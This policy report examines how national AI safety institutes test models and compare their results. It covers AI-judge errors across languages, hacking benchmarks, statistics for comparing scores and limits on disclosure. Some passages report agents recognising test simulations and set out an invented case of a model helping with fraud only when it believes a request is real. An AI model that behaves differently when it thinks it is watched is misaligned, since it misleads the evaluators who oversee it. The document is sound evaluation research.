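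In English, annotators also noticed at least two attempts by Model A and five by Model B in which the agent seemed to recognise the simulation. In one attempt, the agent made up an identity for a government form and described the task as an exercise. The score does not show whether such an agent would have refused if it had believed the request was real.

### How often AI judges agreed with people

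Automatic scoring is only useful if it roughly matches human verdicts. The February and July exercises both measured this, and the table shows the percentage of cases in which an AI judge and a human annotator disagreed. Where a July cell has two figures, the first is for fraud and the second for leaks.

| Language | February 2025 | July 2025, Model C | July 2025, Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 or less | 12 / 20 | 16 / 34 |
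| French | 8.3 | 10 / 20 | 14 / 34 |
| Korean | 6.7 | 9 / 25 | 16 / 28 |
| Farsi | 8.9 | 22 overall | 27 overall |
| Hindi | not tested | 27 / 25 | 44 / 52 |
| Kiswahili | 5 or less | 30 / 45 | 38 / 45 |
| Telugu | 15.0 | 35–40 overall | 35–40 overall |
| Mandarin | 10.6 | 34 / 52 | 45 / 65 |
| Japanese | 18.9 | compared pass rates instead | compared pass rates instead |

UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports average disagreement in July of about 23% for Model C and 28% for Model D. Seah and colleagues found the most disagreement in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Australia's figures for Mandarin are higher still. Some of the teams' figures exceed the main report's ranges (15–36% for Model C and 23–41% for Model D). The main report leaves out cases that humans could not score, but some teams may have counted them as disagreements.

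Part of the weakness came from using Model D as a judge, since its developer claims support for English only. But Model C, a large closed model with multilingual abilities, also disagreed with humans in more than a third of cases in Kiswahili and Telugu.

Disagreement between human annotators and AI judges in Kiswahili rose from 5% or less in February to around 40% in July. The July exercise tested agents, whose long records of actions are harder to judge than a single answer, and it used different models as judges. The annotators' instructions also changed. In February they could see the AI judge's verdict while they scored, which may have swayed them, but in July the organisers kept the verdicts off the main scoring sheet. The February figures may therefore make AI judges look better than they are.

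An overall disagreement rate can also hide which mistakes the judge makes. In February, Japan's team compared the judge with humans on 800 answers, 400 from each model. The judge and the humans disagreed about whether an answer was acceptable in only 59 cases, or about 7%. But in all 59, the judge accepted an answer that the humans found unacceptable. The humans found only 111 answers unacceptable, so the judge missed more than half of them.

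The usual cause was an answer that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. In July, judges also passed agents that started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, which humans counted as partial compliance.

Judges were too lenient on some tests and too strict on others. In Japan's July comparison, a judge passed 58% of Model A's responses to harmful requests in Japanese, while humans passed 44%. On tasks with planted instructions, the judge passed 29% and humans 58%. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in an average, so an overall pass rate can look about right when both of its parts are wrong.

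For international monitoring, the more serious problem is that an AI judge can report a difference between languages that does not exist. In one July task, the user asked the agent to pose as a salesperson and give a customer a payment code to dial. Humans decided that both agents carried out the harmful request in both English and Telugu. Model D, acting as judge, failed the English attempt but passed the Telugu one. Canada's team checked for this pattern in Farsi. In 5% of cases for Model C and 15% for Model D, the judge reported a difference between languages where humans had seen none.

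Human reviewers are also inconsistent. In February, four Korean reviewers disagreed significantly on several answers, and some reviewers scored the same answer differently the second time. Some of the disagreement in the table is therefore human error, but that does not explain why disagreement is so much higher in some languages. A report to all UN members that relied on automatic scores would be least reliable for speakers of those languages.

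### July 2025: hacking tasks under different settings

The hacking strand avoided most of these scoring problems, because an agent either finds the hidden piece of text or does not, so the testers could study settings. The three members that ran the tests were the EU's AI Office, UK AISI and Australia, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Staff from Kenya, Canada and Korea helped analyse the records.

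They tested two open-weight models, which the report calls Model E and Model F, on two public sets of hacking puzzles, Cybench (40 professional-level tasks) and InterCode (79 easier ones). The testers used an American implementation of Cybench, although the United States did not take part. Each model had ten attempts per task, up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and tools for running commands and Python programs. The testers then changed one setting at a time.

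| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Temperature (randomness of output) from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average score on InterCode fell by about 39%; Model F was much less sensitive |
| Token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million | Almost no additional successes |
| Prompt with extra reasoning instructions | On InterCode, Model E fell from 67.5% to 62.0% and Model F from 56.5% to 55.6% |
| Prompt with a worked example | On InterCode, Model E fell from 67.5% to 62.8% and Model F from 56.5% to 50.8% |
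| No Python tool | Slightly lower scores, but token use on InterCode rose 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F |
| Ten attempts instead of five | Little further reduction in uncertainty |

The choice of benchmark affected the results more than any setting did. Under the standard prompt, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of InterCode attempts and 10.5% of Cybench attempts. In a statistical model fitted to all the results, changes to prompts and tools had no significant effect. Temperature had a significant effect only for Model E, possibly because the two models' other sampling settings differed.

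The analysis and charts in the report show that Model E's performance fell as temperature rose, but the list of key findings and UK AISI's own summary wrongly attribute the fall to Model F. A reviewer who read only a summary would repeat the error.

Model E reached the token limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit did not help because the model was mostly repeating itself. This result probably does not apply to stronger models. Seah and colleagues warned that a low limit could understate what more capable models can do, and UK AISI's later work on token limits supports this.

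Results also varied between attempts under identical settings. Model F solved 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks in some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same on 39. A tester who reports the average success rate will therefore publish a much lower number than one who reports the share of tasks solved at least once in ten tries. The second number may be more useful to a government worried about attackers, because attackers can try again.

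Some failures were the testers' fault. In one task, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when the file was "encrypt.py", and that alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, the simulated computer could not download a file that staff could open in an ordinary browser, and both models failed all ten attempts. A search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed cases and 13% of Model E's. A better agent could have worked around many of these faults, so they do not invalidate the scores, but they probably make the models look weaker than they were.

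### Since July 2025

Adan and colleagues catalogued every member institute's role in these three exercises and found no later exercise published by the Network. Two members have continued on a smaller scale. In the July exercise, agents had mishandled sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. The Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) and its Korean counterpart followed this up and published the results in June 2026 as *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*.

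The Network's most recent joint results are therefore for models that were available in July 2025, and the report does not name the models. The better of the two hacking agents succeeded in about one in ten attempts at professional-level puzzles. Within a year, GPT-5.5 had broken into a simulated company network from start to finish in a UK AISI test. The UN Panel would have to get evidence on current models from results that the institutes produced separately, without the shared code and logs that let the pilot's teams find out why their scores differed.

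## Making results from different institutes comparable

Joint exercises need staff from several countries to work on the same models at the same time. Written guidance takes less work, and the Network's members turned to it instead in 2026. If two institutes test current models separately but follow the same guidance, an outsider such as the UN Panel might still be able to compare their results. That depends partly on which choices the guidance leaves to each institute. It also depends on statistics, because two careful institutes will rarely get exactly the same score.

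### What members had agreed by early 2026

At their December 2025 meeting in San Diego, members identified eight areas of consensus. Three are general principles about clear objectives, repeatable methods and estimates of uncertainty. The other five, as the AI Security Institute lists them, are more practical. Evaluators should decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, and set up the test accordingly. They should check the quality of their results even when money is short, for example by reading transcripts of what the model did. They should also report each test separately, write headline findings that non-specialists can follow, and consider how models perform in different languages and cultures.

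Reporting each domain's score separately would probably help the UN Panel most. Readers need those scores to change the weights of the domains behind CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Members left five questions open, including what to disclose, how to test whole systems and how flexible a standard report template should be. Another was whether every test needs a risk model, which is a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. A score on hacking puzzles, for instance, is weak evidence of the danger to hospitals unless someone has shown that attacking a hospital takes the same skills. The last question was what an evaluator with little money should do first. The AI Security Institute reports that France's institute has since suggested starting with light tests to see whether there is anything to investigate.

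Much of the San Diego consensus matches an American draft, NIST AI 800-2, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced in January 2026. The draft sets out voluntary practices for tests in which a model attempts fixed tasks and a computer marks the answers. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST called the consensus preliminary and wrote that it reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including this draft. NIST took comments on the draft until 31 March, and in July the Network was still citing the initial version. Institutes that follow the Network's guidance are therefore partly following an American text that NIST may still revise.

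Researchers at Princeton objected that accuracy is "necessary but insufficient" as an objective and asked NIST to add reliability. Two models can both score 50% on a set of tasks, one by always solving the same half and the other by solving each task half the time. An attacker could depend on the first model for certain tasks, but would have to keep retrying with the second.

### The July 2026 best practice document

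*Best Practice* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a 20-page manual for organisations that test other people's models. It covers existing tests that a computer can mark, such as multiple-choice questions.

Evaluators begin with the purpose of the test, such as comparing several models or assessing the risk that criminals will use one for hacking. They define the ability they want to measure and explain why the tasks would reveal it. They then look for a public benchmark of suitable difficulty, with enough varied items and little chance that the model has already seen the answers. Next they write the protocol, experiment with prompts and settings, label each version of their code, and try small runs before the full one. Throughout, they read transcripts to look for faults.

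To make results comparable, the Network separates scoring from the way the model produces its answers. Scoring should always use the same criteria, marking guide and grader, because otherwise a difference between two scores may come from the marking. Prompts and settings may differ if the purpose requires it. An evaluator comparing how models respond to one prompt should keep the settings constant, while an evaluator measuring the most that each model can do should adapt the prompt to the model, since a badly suited prompt is a poor test of its abilities.

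The 2024 pilot contained both kinds of difference. The rule forbids the mismatch in how answers were extracted on the mathematics problems, but allows the extra work the American team put into its prompt for the reading test.

Two institutes could therefore follow the guidance exactly and still publish scores that an outsider cannot compare. The Network wrote the rule for comparisons between models, versions and dates, all of which a single evaluator can control. It did not choose a prompt or a token limit for different institutes to share. Institutes could address this by publishing two scores for each model, one from a shared plain setup and one from their own best effort. The first would show whether they measure alike, and the second would show what their elicitation added. This would cost more, and the Network has not settled whether a cheaper version of a test counts as good practice.

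The Network also warns evaluators not to adjust prompts on the same items that produce the final score. It suggests exploring with two to five items, tuning prompts on 70–80% of the items, and taking the reported score from the remaining 20–30%, which stay unseen until the end. It calls these shares a rule of thumb, and they suit large benchmarks better than small ones. ExploitBench has 41 items, so holding out a quarter would leave about ten for the final score. If a model solved half of those ten, the margin of error would be about 32 percentage points either way. Two institutes that divided the items differently would also report scores on different items.

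Two institutes can get different results from the same downloadable model if different companies host it, because one company may compress the model or limit how much text it can read while the other does not. The Network advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and to investigate large differences. This should catch faults, but if evaluators look for mistakes only when they disagree with the developer, their results will probably drift towards the developer's figures.

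### The tests that the Network left out

The Network chose not to cover how to build a new test or how to interpret results. It also left out several kinds of test, and for some of them it refers readers to guidance from elsewhere, including METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, and the think tank RAND. The main omissions are:

| Kind of test | What it could tell governments about severe risks | Guidance the Network refers to |
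|---|---|---|
| Agent tests | Whether a model can carry out a long attack by itself | NIST AI 800-2, METR's example protocol, two academic papers |
| Safeguard tests | How easily users can get around a model's refusals | None |
| Propensity tests | How often a model chooses to deceive or break rules | None |
| Uplift studies | Whether a novice can do something dangerous only with the model's help | RAND's suggestions for evaluators |
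| Expert capability assessment | Whether a model can do specialist work at a professional level | None |

Most of the institutes' published evidence on severe risks comes from tests in this table. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 used an agent benchmark and a simulated company network. A CAISI safeguard test found that GLM-5.2 helps with attacks when the user states no bad intention. Question sets such as DualChem do fall within the Network's scope, but they test only a model's knowledge.

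The Network's choice is still defensible. It wrote the manual for new evaluators, who will probably start with automated tests, and for businesses and governments that want to adopt AI. It also notes that many of the manual's practices apply to agents. That seems right for keeping logs, labelling versions and setting aside items for the final score. But an agent test also requires choices that a question set doesn't, such as which tools the agent gets and how the simulated computer network behaves.

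The Network's planned guidance on agents and NIST's draft on uplift studies may soon close some of the gaps. The Network has said only that future publications may address safeguard and propensity tests. Safeguard tests will also be hard to standardise, because developers can train their models to refuse any fixed set of jailbreaks once it is public.

### Telling a real disagreement from chance

If two institutes do use the same scoring and similar settings, a reader can work out whether the gap between their scores is larger than chance would produce. Suppose a model succeeds on a proportion p of n items. The standard error measures how far that score would typically move if the testers had drawn a different set of similar items:

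SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The expanded uncertainty, U, is two standard errors. The range from p − U to p + U will contain the model's true success rate in about 95% of such tests. For a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (July 2026) gives a range of 74% to 89%. The simpler p ± U gives about 75% to 91%, which is close enough for most purposes.

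Calibration laboratories that measure the same object use a figure called the normalised error to compare their results. It divides the difference between two results by their combined uncertainty:

E = |x₁ − x₂| / √(U₁² + U₂²)

A value above 1 means that the laboratories disagree by more than their stated uncertainties explain.

In an invented example, two institutes test the same model on 200 items each. One reports a success rate of 60% and the other 46%.

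U₁ = 2 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200) = 6.9 points

U₂ = 2 × √(0.46 × 0.54 / 200) = 7.0 points

E = 14 / √(6.9² + 7.0²) = 1.4

Chance alone would produce a gap this large in only about one of every 200 comparisons, so the institutes should look for a difference in their methods. If the second institute had reported 52%, E would have been 0.8 and chance could reasonably have explained the gap.

A value of E below 1 can also mean that the test was too small to find a disagreement. For scores near 50%, two institutes that each used 40 items would have to differ by about 22 points for E to exceed 1. To detect a gap of 5 points, each would need about 800 items. Cybench, ExploitBench and InterCode all have far fewer items.

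Some readers check instead whether the two ranges overlap. The Canadian institute uses this test to show that scores of 83 and 87 out of 100 may not differ meaningfully. That conclusion holds, since E is only 0.4. But ranges can overlap even when the scores really differ. With 200 items each, scores of 60% and 49% have overlapping ranges (53–67% and 42–56%), yet E is 1.1.

The formula also fails at the extremes. A model that gets everything right has a standard error of zero, which is why GPT-5.5 can score 100.0 ± 0.0 on a set of mathematics problems. The same happens when a model never succeeds, which is the result governments would most like to rely on for dangerous abilities. If a model fails all ten attempts at an attack, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%. Evaluators should report that upper limit instead of zero.

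### When both institutes use the same questions

These formulas assume that each item is an independent draw from a large pool of similar items, and that the two institutes drew their items separately. Institutes that use the same public benchmark break the second assumption. If the benchmark happens to contain unusually hard questions, both scores fall, so chance in the selection of questions explains less of the gap between the scores.

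The remedy is to compare the results item by item. In the invented example, suppose that both institutes used the same 200 items. Both recorded a success on 80 of them, only the first did on 40, only the second did on 12, and neither did on 68. The scores are still 60% and 46%, but the uncertainty of the difference now depends on the 52 items where the institutes disagree:

U = 2 × √(((40 + 12) / 200 − 0.14²) / 200) = 6.9 points

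E = 14 / 6.9 = 2.0

The change can reverse a conclusion. The second row below assumes that the institutes disagree on 44 of the 200 items.

| Invented scores | E if each institute used its own items | E if both used the same items |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 46% | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 60% and 52% | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Someone who applies the simple formula to a shared benchmark may therefore attribute a real disagreement to chance. The item-by-item method requires knowing which items the model solved at each institute, and institutes rarely publish this.

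The right margin of error also depends on what the score is meant to describe. In the NIST publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, performance on the wider pool of similar questions. They reanalysed the results of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. The simple formula suits generalised accuracy but gives too wide a margin for benchmark accuracy.

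Other institutes can use a margin of error only if they know how it is defined. CAISI's score for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, 21.4 ± 0.9, almost certainly describes benchmark accuracy, because the simple formula would give a margin of about 13 points for only 41 items. The narrow margin is the right one for comparing this score with the 24% that the British and American institutes later reported on the same benchmark. Assuming the later result was equally precise, E is about 2.0 if 0.9 is two standard errors, and about 1.0, which is borderline, if 0.9 is one standard error.

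Repeated attempts can also make a result look more precise than it is. In the July 2025 exercise, a model made ten attempts at each of Cybench's 40 tasks and succeeded 10.5% of the time. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points if all 400 attempts are treated as independent, and about 10 if only the 40 tasks are counted. The correct margin for similar tasks in general lies somewhere in between, because ten attempts at one task provide less information than one attempt at each of ten tasks.

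For generalised accuracy, NIST suggests a statistical model similar to the item response theory that CAISI uses. It usually gives narrower margins of error than the simple formula, but relies on more assumptions about the data. It can also reveal differences that an average hides. In one NIST example, AI models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, but their answers to any single question were more consistent on the set about tables than on the set about logical arguments. The Princeton researchers wanted evaluators to report this kind of unreliability.

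### Errors that a comparison cannot find

An E below 1 shows that two institutes' results agree, but both may be wrong. Calibration laboratories can check their results against a weight that a more accurate laboratory has already measured. No such reference exists for a model's ability to hack or help with a weapon, so comparing two institutes' results will not reveal an error they share.

Weak elicitation is one such error. Two institutes that both tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics without its developer's recommended prompt would have agreed on a figure that was too low. Scores can also disagree when neither team made a mistake, as on the reading test in the 2024 pilot, where E for the British and American scores is at least 9. The formula shows that the teams did different things, but only their notes explain what they did. The Network therefore asks evaluators to record each change to a prompt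 or setting, the reason for it and its effect, including for versions they abandoned.

Contamination, where a model has trained on the test questions, would raise the score at every institute that uses those questions. The Canadian institute recommends keeping part of each benchmark private and comparing the model's scores on the two parts. If the parts are equally difficult, a model that scores much better on the public one has probably seen it before. The private part may have to be large, because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training. In July 2026 NIST launched AITE, a voluntary testing programme that uses blind data and is open to outside models. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (2026) reports that NIST warned against reading too much into early results, because the first version has few data sets and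 tasks.

Private questions complicate comparisons because one institute's set may be harder than another's, and E could exceed 1 for that reason alone. The institutes could correct for this by running the same few open-weight models on both sets. If those models consistently score 10 points lower at one institute, its questions are probably harder, and readers can allow for that when the institutes test a new model.

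Agreement between institutes is uninformative when a benchmark is saturated, meaning that models solve nearly every task. Two institutes would almost certainly agree on near-perfect scores like those in CAISI's school mathematics test. Agreement on scores at the bottom of the scale is also uninformative, so the Network advises evaluators to choose a benchmark whose difficulty suits the models they are testing.

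Construct validity is harder to check, because no calculation shows whether a test measures the intended ability. The Network asks evaluators to justify their choice of tasks, compare the benchmark with others on the same subject and discuss its limits. It also warns that automating the scoring can push evaluators towards abilities that a machine can easily mark. In NIST's reanalysis, the difficulty that question writers had assigned to the GPQA-Diamond science questions was only weakly related to the questions' difficulty for the 22 models. So when an institute reports that a model can solve "expert-level" tasks, readers in other countries should ask whether human experts attempted the same tasks and how they did.

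Evaluation awareness also affects comparisons. The Network advises evaluators to report every case in which a model mentions that it may be in a test, and to discuss how this affects the result. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, and measuring that is still an open research problem. Published counts, such as the few cases annotators noticed in the July 2025 exercise, are therefore minimums.

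Another invented example shows how this could affect two institutes' results. Suppose a model helps with fraud in 40% of attempts when it takes the request to be real, and never helps when it recognises a test. The first institute uses a convincing simulation, which the model recognises in 10% of attempts, so it reports a rate of 36%. The second uses a cruder simulation, which the model recognises in half of attempts, so it reports 20%. With 200 items each, E is 1.8, so the institutes would know something was wrong. But if both had used the crude simulation, they would have agreed on 20%, half the true rate.

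Shared software makes false agreement between institutes' results more likely. The Network encourages evaluators to use common frameworks, such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, because they reduce coding errors and make tests easier to repeat. Institutes that share a framework could run some tests in a second environment, with different wording and tools, to see whether the scores change.

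### What a published result has to include

The Canadian institute proposes that evaluators disclose, at a minimum, the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits and uncertainty of the result, and any conflict of interest. The Network has a longer list of things to record, mainly for evaluators' own files. Combined with what the formulas above require, these lists suggest a minimum record for any result that another country or the UN Panel might reuse:

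| Item | Why a reader elsewhere needs it |
|---|---|
| Purpose, and the ability the test targets | Limits the conclusions that the score can support |
| Model version, host, any compression, and test date | The same model can perform differently on different hosts, and developers update models |
| Time and access the testers had | A short test of an early version deserves less weight |
| Safeguards on or off | Separates what the model can do from what the public can get from it |
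| Benchmark version, number of items, and whether they are public | Allows the reader to calculate uncertainty and judge contamination |
| Prompts, tools, token limit, temperature and reasoning effort | Another tester cannot repeat the result without them |
| Elicitation, including attempts that failed | Shows whether the score is closer to typical or best performance |
| Attempts per item, and how the testers combined them | An average is much lower than the share of items solved at least once |
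| Scoring method, with the version of any AI judge and its agreement with people | Judges make more mistakes in some languages than in others |
| Score, margin of error and the definition of that margin | Allows comparison with other institutes |
| Success or failure on each item | Allows the more accurate comparison when institutes share items |
| Cheating, signs of evaluation awareness, and discarded attempts | Each can change the score without appearing in it |
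| Known limits and links to the developer | Helps the reader judge possible bias |

The row on individual items goes beyond what either the Network or the Canadian institute proposes. Publishing these results need not reveal anything dangerous, because an institute could give an item's number and a pass or fail without the question. Two institutes would have to use the same numbering for their results to be compared.

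Published results rarely come close to this standard. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected 101,955 reported results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one of a minimal set of settings that another tester would need to repeat the result, such as the temperature and the limit on output. Every agent test result lacked both the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent. For the 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both a developer and an outsider had reported, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers supplied none.

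In the same data, one result can seldom be checked against another, because only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark. Where several parties had, the rate of disagreement depends on how it is counted. Disagreement exceeded a 5% threshold in 7.2% of those combinations, but in 51.9% of the 181 cases where different organisations reported the same metric. Reuel and colleagues used the same threshold for tests of every size, so some of these gaps may be due to chance and some smaller ones may be real. Their collection comes mostly from public leaderboards, developers and volunteers, and it over-represents tests in English. It describes the field as a whole, and the institutes' own reports tend to be more detailed.

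Several templates could help. CAISI has one for evaluation reports, and in July NIST published a draft set for public documents about AI in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). Reuel and colleagues designed a format that accepts incomplete records, is filled in from public sources where possible, and shows which fields are empty. This format would probably suit the UN Panel best, because the Panel cannot make an institute complete a form but could publish the empty fields beside every score it cites.

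## What institutes may disclose

A reader in another country needs a detailed record before reusing a test result, but the institute that produced it may not be free to release every part. Developers treat details of unreleased models as trade secrets. Some prompts and answers would help an attacker. Questions stop being a useful test once models have trained on them, and governments classify some tests altogether. An institute that has to withhold part of a result can often still release something useful, and how much depends on why it is withholding the rest.

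### Trade secrets and agreements with developers

A developer that lets an institute test a model before release reveals commercially valuable information, such as how good the model is, when it will come out and sometimes how it works. The law generally protects a trade secret only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so developers have good reason to demand confidentiality in return for access. Much of this information loses its value quickly, though, because anyone can measure what the model can do once it is on sale.

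The published agreements contain little about publishing results. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, published in 2025 by the British technology ministry (DSIT), gives UK AISI priority access to Google's frontier models and provides for exchanging technical information. It lasts 36 months, is not legally binding, and has no clause on whether the institute may publish its findings. It allows for separate binding agreements, which could contain such a clause. A second memorandum provides for joint publications, according to UK AISI, but its first subjects are how to monitor models' written reasoning and how AI affects the economy.

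The American agreements are similar. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing. NIST said the three agreements of May 2026 support information-sharing, voluntary product improvements and a clear understanding of AI within government, but did not mention public reports. White House officials then told the centre to take the announcement down, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

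None of these texts shows whether a developer can review, delay or block a report. Even without such a right, developers have influence, because an institute that publishes over a developer's objections may not get to test that developer's next model.

The EU's AI Office can compel access to general-purpose AI models, but Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, and anyone else involved in applying the Act, to protect trade secrets (including source code), security interests and the conduct of inspections. The Commission may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if it has an arrangement with them that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The UN Panel is not a regulator, so this exception probably does not cover it.

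The Commission could still publish findings that contain nothing confidential. How much becomes public also depends on each jurisdiction's choices. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice supply their safety policies to the AI Office, while California requires large developers to publish theirs (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

### Results that would help an attacker

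A safeguard test can produce a prompt that makes a model help with a cyberattack, and anyone who reads the prompt can use it. Publishing graded answers from a test of biological knowledge is also risky, because a novice who asks a model for help with a weapon wouldn't otherwise know which answers are right.

Institutes usually tell the developer about a weakness before publishing it. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can fix the weakness, so publishing it then does less harm. Developers of open-weight models cannot recall copies already downloaded, so a weakness may stay useful to attackers for years. CAISI reduced this problem in its GLM-5.2 evaluation by testing with jailbreaks that were already public.

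Publishing a success rate reveals much less than publishing a prompt, but it can still help criminals. If an institute named the model that gives the best help with a chemical weapon, criminals would know which model to download. This is one reason to publish some results without model names.

The Network has not agreed on a common disclosure rule, so each institute decides for itself, and two institutes with the same finding may release different amounts of information.

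### Keeping test questions private

A leak can make a model look as if it has improved. Suppose a model can solve half of the 200 questions in a private test. If 40 of the questions leak and the next version memorises their answers, its expected score rises without any gain in ability:

(160 × 0.5 + 40) / 200 = 60%

A monitor who tracked this test would report ten points of progress that had not happened. Institutes therefore keep some test questions private, as CAISI did with two of its tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

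When an institute tests a closed model on the developer's servers, it reveals its questions to the developer, which could store them. The European Commission can require a provider to switch off logging, but institutes that rely on voluntary access have to negotiate this. In March 2026, CAISI began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

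An institute can keep its questions secret while they are in use and publish them after it has replaced them, as exam boards do with past papers. Outsiders could then judge, a year or two after the result, whether the questions measured what the institute claimed. Questions that reveal how to do something dangerous would have to stay private.

### State secrets and the American order of June 2026

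A test built on a government's classified knowledge of weapons or hacking can reveal some of that knowledge. An institute can weigh the harm of publishing a jailbreak against the benefit, but it usually has no such discretion over classified information. Until the government declassifies the information, officials who share it with people without clearance may be committing a crime.

The United States extended this kind of secrecy to AI testing in 2026. President Trump signed executive order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify after consulting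 other officials. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not mention foreign institutes or international bodies.

Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The terms include confidentiality and nondisclosure. The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

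The Congressional Research Service noted that the order does not define a covered frontier model. Tanner and colleagues found no stated purpose for the 30 days of access beyond identifying covered models, and wrote that it was unclear whether this access would feed CAISI's evaluations or run parallel to them. The Treasury, the NSA and the national cybersecurity agency lead the work, while NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is only consulted.

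The government has also kept the details of the voluntary framework secret. The White House said it finalised the framework on 1 August, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, sued a month later for information about the framework's contents, participating companies and legal basis. The framework was still not public on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The government reached an agreement with the nonprofit later that month, but in November the government declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Other governments therefore cannot tell which models the United States has assessed under the framework,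 or what a model has to do to count as dangerous.

The order covers only hacking ability, so it gives no legal reason to withhold tests of, say, fraud or chemistry. But the Wall Street Journal reported that officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing model assessments while agencies implemented the order, although it kept testing models internally. In a letter of 26 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to "allow [CAISI's] research to be published" to the extent possible (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid them.

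The halt was not complete, because CAISI still published its reports on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July.

### What becomes public

Institutes' results reach the public in several forms, and some never do.

Named results are the most useful. For example, CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro names the model, the tests and the scores, so another institute can repeat the public tests.

Some institutes publish scores without naming the model, as the Network did in its joint exercises. This suited the exercises, which were about testing methods, but it is a serious loss for monitoring because outsiders cannot link a score to a release date or compare it with other tests of the same model.

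Other findings appear only in the developer's own report. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Such reports show that outsiders tested the model, but the developer writes them, and a reader usually cannot tell whether the institute found other problems or how hard it looked.

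Many evaluations produce no public report. CAISI had completed at least 40 evaluations by May 2026 but has published reports on far fewer. Some of the unpublished ones may have been routine, but outsiders cannot check.

The published evaluations are therefore a biased sample. The American assessments of DeepSeek's models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 all focus on Chinese open-weight models and include American models mainly for comparison. This has an innocent explanation, since anyone can download open-weight models and test them without a confidentiality agreement. But a UN report that relied on these assessments would describe the weaknesses of Chinese models in much more detail than those of American ones. The British institute has published results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview by name, which only partly corrects the imbalance.

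### Whether secrecy rules out international use

Institutes have most reason to withhold the results that matter most to other governments, which are those on models that could help with weapons or serious cyberattacks. National evaluations could still feed some UN monitoring, because synthesis, surveillance and verification need different amounts of information.

| Use | What it needs from an institute | What can stay secret | Main damage from secrecy |
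|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | Public reports with the model, date, method and uncertainty | Working jailbreaks, private questions, most transcripts | Institutes choose what to publish, which biases the evidence |
| Surveillance | Regular scores for important new models under one protocol | Questions and transcripts, and model names if code names stay the same | Gaps when an institute stops publishing |
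| Verification | The exact system, the full records and freedom to report | Nothing that bears on the claim, although the inspector can keep it from the public | The inspector cannot check the claim |

Institutes can share trends with other countries even when they cannot share the raw records. If the British and American institutes published every six months how far the best model had got through their simulated company network, other governments would learn how quickly models' attack skills were improving. But publishing the records of what the models typed would show how they broke in and let future models train on the solution.

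A threshold finding reveals even less. Without naming any model, an institute could report that at least one on public sale can complete the whole attack. That might be enough for a government deciding whether to strengthen its hospitals' defences, but only if the institute also published the threshold. If the United States announced that a model was a covered frontier model, other governments would know that the NSA was concerned but not what the model could do.

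However, readers have to take a bare summary on trust. They could spot that the summary of the July 2025 exercise mixed up two models only because the full report was public. A final score can also hide what happened during a test. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that checking the final result can miss a serious mistake an agent made along the way.

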